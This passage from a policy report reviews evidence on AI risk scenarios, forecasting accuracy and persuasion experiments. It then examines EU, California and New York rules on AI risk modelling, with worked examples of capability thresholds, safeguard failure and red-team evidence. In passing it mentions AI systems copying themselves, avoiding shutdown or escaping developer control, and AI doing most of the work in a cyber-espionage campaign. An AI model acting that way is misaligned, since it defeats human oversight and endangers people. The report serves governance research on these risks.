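Dividing possible futures into more specific scenarios can also inflate probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts about the possible futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. When experts divided the broad possibilities this way and judged each scenario, their probabilities added up to well over 100%. The experts who were most open to different points of view, and who usually forecast better, were the most affected because they could find something plausible in every scenario.

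Suppose an official puts the probability of a major AI disaster before 2040 at 30% and of no disaster at 70%. Asked separately about disasters from cyber attacks, engineered diseases, loss of control and everything else, the official says 15%, 10%, 12% and 8%. If no two of these can happen together, the probability of a disaster is now 45%, and adding the 70% for no disaster gives 115%. The longer list may have corrected an estimate that was too low, or it may have led the official to give each item too much attention. Analysts in Mandel and colleagues' experiment also tended to give higher totals when a possibility was split into parts, with or without special training.

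Other studies found that considering several scenarios can reduce overconfidence. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people who explained how an event might turn out one way came to think that outcome more likely. Explaining a second outcome as well removed most of this effect, but only if the second outcome was plausible. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that management students generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through contrasting scenarios, though very extreme scenarios worked less well. The US National Academies, writing about intelligence analysis, say that people are naturally good at finding reasons for the explanation they prefer, but can produce reasons against it when required to.

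Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. Each story makes its own outcome feel more likely than it should, so telling both a fast story and a slow one adds belief to both ends of the range instead of to a single future. Someone who was sure that AI would automate coding in 2029 or 2030 may start to consider 2027 and 2040. This is usually an improvement, since most people's ranges are too narrow. It becomes a problem when planners have to give each scenario a probability, because all the probabilities will be too high. Planners can keep the benefit by first using the stories to widen the range, then making the probabilities add up to 100%.

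The explanation also implies that the scenarios have to describe contrasting futures. GO-Science's first set did this only in part, because none of its futures was largely favourable.

### What people believe after reading about AI risk

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, is the closest thing to a direct test of an AI scenario. Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four passages. One passage came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention catastrophe.

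The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Some participants objected that the writer had extrapolated a trend without showing that it would continue, an objection also raised against *AI 2027*.

Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups of that size would usually detect only differences larger than about 0.8 standard deviations. The survey is therefore good evidence that a short passage does not greatly change experts' views, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

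Members of the public may be easier to persuade. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI, although this question was the closest to the takeover stories. In the main experiment, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference, so the content of the articles probably mattered more than their style.

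The largest change came at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and their confidence in their estimates also rose. People who attend such an event are not typical, and there was no comparison group. Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, is also a co-author of the book. The result shows that an event can change people's stated probabilities substantially, but it doesn't show whether the new ones are better.

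Forecast dates may matter less than *AI 2027* or its critics assume. In a March 2024 survey experiment reported by UC Merced, Anil Menon and a colleague told participants that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. Those given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed. One might expect the date to matter more here than for a distant catastrophe, because the participants' own jobs were at stake.

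A story about the reader's own life can have a stronger effect. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built a program in which people write a story about how a policy problem would affect them, while an AI suggests what might come next. They compared this with a story written by an expert and with using the program to write about an unrelated topic. They ran one experiment on cuts to science funding, with 1,007 people, and another on cyber attacks against satellites, with 894.

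| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
|---|---|---|
| How close the problem felt, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Support for action, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for action, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personal story made both problems feel closer by about the same amount, but it changed policy opinions much more for satellites. For both subjects, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew less. Many officials know little about advanced AI, so a story might influence them too, whether or not it was accurate. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how people felt and what they supported, but not whether they judged the risk correctly.

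None of these experiments compared one AI scenario with a set of contrasting ones, or checked whether readers later made better forecasts. Researchers could do both fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read *AI 2027*, the OECD's four trajectories or no scenario, then asking everyone to forecast developments over the following year.

### Giving numbers to decision-makers

Intelligence agencies have often preferred phrases such as "likely" to percentages, partly from fear that numbers would make a guess look like a measurement. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear in survey experiments that gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the risks assessed in either words or numbers.

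The participants who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, so the numbers seem to have made them more cautious. But when Friedman and colleagues asked people to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at the task. For example, a weak analyst who would have written "very likely" might write "95%" and make a larger error.

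An AI company or government could therefore benefit from giving officials numbers, but would still have to worry about who produced them. The cautious response is also harder to interpret in AI policy than in a decision about a military raid, because one official may consider it risky to release a powerful model while another may consider it risky to restrict one and let a rival country get ahead. Both might want more information, but waiting for it could be the most dangerous choice if AI is improving quickly.

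Overconfidence is common among officials, but training can reduce it. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes four years of forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored. Forecasters who had less than an hour of training were 6% to 11% more accurate than those who had none.

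The tournaments used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. An improvement of 10% would reduce an average score of 0.20 to 0.18. That improvement is modest, but the evidence for it is better than for most of the methods above, because the forecasters were answering real questions whose answers nobody yet knew. However, those questions were about geopolitics and most were resolved within about a year, unlike questions about an AI catastrophe.

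### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether careful discussion could settle the disagreement about AI risk. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts in the field who were worried about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

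| Median answer | Sceptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

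The participants who were more worried about AI lowered their risk estimates by five percentage points, but many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement.

The last three rows of the table explain a lot of the disagreement. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and both thought it could eventually do terrible harm. The sceptics expected that society would change slowly, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that people would respond to the danger. The worriers were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. Even with clearly stated premises, an argument like Carlsmith's is unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts such theoretical arguments altogether.

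#### How much the best crux explained

FRI also asked the participants to find cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or about 5%. Many familiar topics, including AI's near-term effect on the economy, were not strong cruxes.

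An invented example shows why a good crux may do so little to narrow a disagreement. A worrier puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the probability that METR will find the dangerous abilities at 70%. She would move to 23% if it did and 13% if it didn't. These average to her present 20% (0.7 × 23% + 0.3 × 13%) because that estimate already allows for what she expects to learn. A sceptic puts catastrophe at 0.12% and the discovery at 10%, and would move to 1% if it happened and about 0.02% if it didn't. The discovery would raise the sceptic's estimate eightfold but widen the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to 22. Without the discovery, the gap would shrink to 13.

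Measuring the gap in percentage points therefore hides some large changes of mind. The sceptic might well support new rules after such a discovery, even though the two sides' estimates would be further apart than before. An official looking for agreement on what to do may find it more useful to ask each side what evidence would change the policy it supports than what would change its estimate of catastrophe.

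The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration. The project had no comparison group that argued without the structure, so it cannot show whether the structure helped a little or not at all. The participants were also chosen because they disagreed strongly, which makes them harder to persuade than most readers of a risk report.

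One reader of the results argued that when a long argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, this is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. That depends on whether people with such records are also good at forecasting AI.

### How good the forecasters were on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from its 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, with the answers to the first 38 questions, four of which were about AI's abilities. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

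| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters underestimated its progress by more. Both groups overestimated progress in two other technologies, expecting green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did and machines to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate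 than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

More recent forecasts have had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that began on 20 April, when AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours.

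Mathematics was a bigger surprise. In late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the most famous problems in mathematics. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). That September, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes.

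Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of such forecasts, including some he made as a member of the institute's panel. He finds that AI company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. He attributes many of his own errors to choosing figures halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, because he was unsure whether the faster progress would last. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on total economic output and employment so far.

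This last result is a reason to be careful about using the record against the sceptics. They underestimated AI progress, but their low estimates of catastrophe depended mainly on how society would respond and how hard it is to kill everyone, and they could still be right about those. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on the questions settled so far and their estimates of long-term risk, so an official who picks out the most accurate forecasters cannot expect them to agree about extinction.

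The forecasting record is more useful for a risk model's early steps than for its steps about harm, which need separate evidence. A modeller who needs a date for some AI ability should probably assume that a forecasting panel's median is too late, or at least work out what happens if the ability arrives years earlier.

### Whether decisions improve

None of these experiments followed a government or company to see whether a risk model, a safety case or a set of scenarios led it to make a better decision about AI. Friedman and colleagues came closest. Their participants chose differently when they saw numbers, but the decisions were hypothetical, so there were no outcomes by which to judge the choices.

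Such a trial would be hard to run. If a government uses a risk model, restricts an AI system and suffers no disaster, nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction. A good decision can also turn out badly by chance. Researchers would have to judge decisions by how people made them, or study many smaller decisions that produce results quickly, such as which software flaws a company repairs first. They could also plant a serious gap in a risk model and see whether officials using the model notice the gap, as SaferAI did with its one expert reviewer.

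According to Alexander, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test how well AI systems predict the effects of a choice. They can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to compare the outcomes, which is impossible with real history. The same approach could test risk models and scenarios by giving them to some players and giving others only the raw information.

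AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, so governments may soon ask them to supply the numbers in risk models. Those numbers are mostly conditional, such as the chance of a successful attack *if* a model's safeguards fail. About a year ago, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Newer systems are probably better, and the institute expects more thorough results within a few months.

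## Laws that call for AI risk modelling

Governments have begun to ask for AI risk models, although nobody has yet shown that such models improve decisions about AI. The European Union wants companies to model and estimate the largest risks from their most advanced AI models. California and New York ask mainly for thresholds and published assessments. None of the three prescribes a method, so companies make most of the important choices themselves.

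### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale dangers arising specifically from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies sign it voluntarily, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the relevant text and a statement by the experts who led the drafting, who expected these duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

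A company that signs must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it writes scenarios, models the pathways by which the harm could happen, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can take several forms:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix in words, such as an unlikely event with a high impact
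- a matrix in figures, with a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros
- a probability distribution

A company can therefore comply without giving any numbers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the modelling and estimation duties a major advance over what companies do now. The duties do at least require a company to explain how a harm would come about. But "moderate" is undefined, which is also a weakness of "low" and "very low" in Anthropic's risk report.

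The code also requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that companies already accept. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that there is no agreed state of the art in AI risk modelling. In *A call for better risk modelling*, Jan and Charbel see this as an opportunity, since academics and campaigners can raise the legal standard by developing better methods. They may be right in the long run, but for now a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company's method fell short of a standard that experts dispute.

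#### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The code leaves this decision to the company, which must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Including risk estimates in a tier's definition is optional. The company then explains why staying within its tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and it may release the model only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable.

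The company must also leave a safety margin, for example in case its testers failed to bring out everything the model can do or somebody gets around the safeguards. The margin must account for uncertainties such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If companies take this seriously, they should set larger margins because forecasters have underestimated AI progress. That record should also affect the estimate each company must make of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached.

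Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and includes its risk modelling results and estimates. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement is close to what Mowshowitz wanted from Anthropic, and it gives the regulator specific conditions to watch for.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

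On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, entered into force on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This should make risk models easier to check, because the danger of a cyber attack depends on both the AI model and the tools connected to it, and one regulator can now examine both.

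### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk in unusual detail. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

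- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

Summaries often give the first figure as 50 deaths, leaving out the injuries. The definition sets a level of harm but no probability, so a developer has to decide how likely an event must be before the risk is "material".

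SaferAI's ransomware model would be of little use for that decision. Each attack costs about $0.8 million, so it would take 1,250 separate incidents to reach $1 billion. The law's category for cyber attacks would probably not apply either, because a gang of ten people directs the attacks in the model. Real cases may be harder to classify. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. A court might have to decide whether the people who chose the targets were exercising "meaningful" oversight.

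The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security information if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

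Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries would cover an unreleased system like Anthropic's Model 2. The public can't obtain them through a records request.

SB 53 does not require developers to model how a capability would lead to harm, so a developer that relied on capability tests alone could probably comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a large AI developer.

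New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an initial version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely follows California's in many respects. The amended law also requires large developers to publish frameworks that explain their approach to catastrophic risk thresholds. BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

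Unlike California, New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer its law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The office might eventually specify what evidence developers need for their claims about risk, which would take New York further than California.

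### Following one finding through the rules

Suppose a company is preparing to release a new model. Its testers build an isolated copy of a software firm's network and tell the model to break in and plant malicious code in the firm's product. The model succeeds without help in 6 of 20 attempts. A real attack like this could spread to thousands of the firm's customers and cause more than $1 billion in damage.

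The company's risk model estimates the chance that somebody will use the new model to cause such an incident within a year of its release. The estimate is 0.02% if the safeguards withstand determined attackers and 0.4% if they don't. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that they won't.

| Stage | What the test or risk model provides | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Write scenarios (EU) | | Which attacks to include, and in how much detail |
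| Test the AI model (EU) | 6 successes in 20 attempts | Whether the copy resembles real networks and whether the testers got the best out of the model |
| Estimate the risk (EU) | 0.02% or 0.4%, depending on the safeguards | How likely the safeguards are to fail, and whether to report figures or a word |
| Compare with the tiers (EU) | Whether a 30% success rate is above the company's threshold | Where to put the threshold and how much margin to leave |
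| Decide on release (EU) | An estimate that the company must take into account | How much weight to give it |
| Publish a summary (California) | The result of the assessment | Whether the risk is "material" and what to redact |

The estimate is one of several considerations in the European decision. If the company has defined its tiers only by capability, raising the estimate from 0.02% to 0.4% would not move the model into a different tier. The company would have to explain why the higher risk was still acceptable, but the code gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

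### Why companies prefer capability thresholds

Most companies had chosen capability thresholds before these laws applied to them. Jackson and colleagues compared companies' 2025 frameworks in their paper on cyber thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level included a model that could automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Amazon's "Critical" level covered a model that would help a moderately skilled person find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks that exploit them. Meta instead based its thresholds on outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risks but had set no thresholds for them.

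A company can test for a capability before release and repeat the test on its next model. To estimate risk, it also has to guess how many criminals will use the model, what they will attack and how well the victims will defend themselves. Those guesses are much harder to check. The EU code reinforces the preference for capability tests by requiring tiers based on capabilities.

As SaferAI objected, a capability threshold leaves out the expected harm. It also doesn't show whether the safeguards attached to it are strong enough. Some thresholds depend on a risk estimate but don't provide one. Google's cyber threshold, for example, is met when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". No benchmark can measure that, so somebody at Google has to judge what a test result implies about expected harm.

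In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk estimates to work out which capabilities would take it past that level. When it tested a new model, it would rely mainly on these capability thresholds. They thought risk estimates were too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, but could have a more direct role if the estimates improved. They also thought regulators were ultimately better placed than companies to set the acceptable level of risk.

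Jackson and colleagues would give the estimate a larger role. In their 2026 proposal, a Bayesian network combines test results, expert judgement and reports of real attacks to calculate the probability of crossing a cyber risk threshold. The network would include defences as well as the AI model's abilities, and crossing the threshold could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. They want quantitative thresholds so that people can see when a model is approaching one. They illustrate the method with phishing and do not propose a single threshold for all cyber risks.

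### When the estimate is on both sides of the limit

Neither the EU nor California has set a numerical limit, but suppose that a regulator allows a 0.1% chance per year of an incident costing more than $1 billion. The company's estimate is 0.02% if its safeguards hold and 0.4% if they fail, so the limit lies between the two. The company could report the more likely figure, 0.02%, and pass. But the overall probability has to allow for both possibilities:

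0.7 × 0.02% + 0.3 × 0.4% = 0.134%

This is above the limit. The average is the right figure because it is the probability that the company's own beliefs imply. A regulator who sets a risk threshold without specifying the average would probably receive many estimates like the first one.

Under the proposal by Koessler and her co-authors, the company would have used its risk model earlier, to choose a threshold for the network test. For simplicity, suppose that the risk is proportional to the AI model's success rate, and that a 30% success rate gives the figures above.

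| Assumption about the safeguards | Success rate at which the risk reaches 0.1% |
|---|---|
| They hold | Never, since even a 100% success rate gives a risk of about 0.07% |
| 30% chance that they fail | About 22% |
| They fail | 7.5% |

If the company had set the threshold at 22%, the result of 6 in 20 (30%) would trigger stronger safeguards. Twenty attempts are too few to be sure that the true rate exceeds 22%, because it could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. More attempts would narrow that range with fairly little effort, and in the meantime a sensible safety margin would mean treating the threshold as crossed.

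This approach doesn't remove the uncertainty about the safeguards, since the company still needed a view on them to choose 22%. But the company chose that threshold before it knew how its new model would perform, when it had less reason to choose a convenient number. However, the threshold can become outdated. If somebody discovers an easy way past the safeguards, the test result will still be 30%, but the right threshold will have fallen to 7.5%.

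A Bayesian network could take account of such a discovery and show which new evidence would be most useful, in this case evidence about the safeguards. Suppose the company hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards, and the team fails. If the team had an 80% chance of beating weak safeguards and no chance of beating strong ones, Bayes' theorem reduces the chance that the safeguards are weak from 30% to about 8%. The average risk falls to 0.05%, and the model passes.

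But if the team would have had only a 30% chance of beating weak safeguards, its failure is much weaker evidence that the safeguards are strong. The chance that they are weak falls only to 23%, and the average risk is still 0.11%, just above the limit. The company's release decision therefore depends on how good its red team was, which the company probably judges itself.

The two proposals can work together. A company could use a network to set its capability threshold and revise it when evidence about attackers, defences or safeguards changes. It would still need a rule for who can change the inputs and when. Without one, the company could raise the threshold whenever a model was about to cross it.

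### Who builds the model and who checks it

A company can, without lying, get an answer that lets it release its product. It can assume that its red team was good, leave out an unlikely scenario, treat dependent safeguards as independent or report "moderate" instead of a number. Staff eager to release a model might honestly find each of these choices reasonable. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it may do little to prevent optimistic assumptions.

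SB 53 also penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks. This makes their promises more credible, but it gives them a reason to promise less. If a company commits to pausing at a 22% success rate, a breach is easier to detect than if it commits to "appropriate measures" when its model becomes "significantly" more capable.

Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought AI developers should at least build the first version of a risk model, because they know the most about their systems. Outside evaluators would then check it, challenge it or extend it with their own information. The participants also warned against letting one organisation help a developer and later audit the same work. The paper suggests investigating whether to assign evaluators at random, which would stop developers from choosing ones they expected to be lenient.

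The EU code generally requires evaluators with no financial or managerial dependence on the company, but a company that searches early and can't find qualified ones may proceed without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty. The code also encourages companies to put an executive who is not responsible for research or products in charge of monitoring risk. But the duty to use outside evaluators covers tests of the AI model and doesn't require anyone outside the company to rebuild the risk model. In the example, evaluators might confirm the 6 successes in 20 attempts without examining the 80% assumption about the red team, even though that assumption had more effect on the outcome.

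American law requires less. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties. In July 2026, members of Congress proposed in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) that licensed outside organisations assess the frameworks of very large developers.

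#### What to disclose

Auditors need the details of a risk model, but the same details could show an attacker which steps are easiest. Workshop participants favoured giving the public the general conclusions and giving trusted technical organisations the detailed scenarios and numbers. Similarly, under the EU code, the AI Office receives a report with only the redactions that national security law requires, and the public receives at most a summary. In METR's review of Anthropic, the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker, which shows why somebody outside the company needs the fuller version.

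Participants also suggested that a model's structure may be more useful to share than its individual numbers, which are more sensitive and apply to fewer situations. Sharing only the structure makes sense for researchers comparing methods, but a regulator checking the red-team example would also need the numbers. The structure is the same whether the team had an 80% or a 30% chance of beating weak safeguards, but the risk is below the limit in only one of those cases.

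A company that looks hard for dangers may also find some that it would be embarrassed or sued for disclosing. The workshop participants therefore suggested legal protection for good-faith reports of risks that nobody has yet fixed. They cited an American aviation system in which NASA, rather than the regulator, collects safety reports. The protection would have to be narrow, or companies could use a report to avoid responsibility for a danger they had decided to ignore.

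#### Where the experts disagree

Workshop participants did not settle how often to update a risk model, but they generally preferred updating in response to specific changes, such as a much more capable AI model or a new type of attack, to updating on a fixed schedule. Under the EU code, a company has to update its report when events undermine its justification, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. The fixed schedule is a useful backstop because a company that wants to keep selling a model has an incentive not to notice that its justification has failed.

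Participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A large Bayesian network can represent more of the interactions among attackers, defences and AI, but they doubted that the available data could support so much detail. Regulators enforcing a threshold also need a model that others can rerun with the same result, which is another reason to prefer a simple one.

Participants saw some appeal in an international body that would compare independent risk models, as the IPCC does for climate change. But they worried that governments and AI companies would press it to understate the risks. A smaller group of specialists might reach conclusions faster, though it could have trouble gaining trust or getting the information it needed.

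Whoever does the checking will need enough skilled people. Workshop participants feared that risk modelling and AI testing were too poorly funded to keep up with new dangers. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code made a similar complaint about the AI Office and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The AI Office might have to send in a better red team to find out whether a company's own red team was as good as the company assumed.
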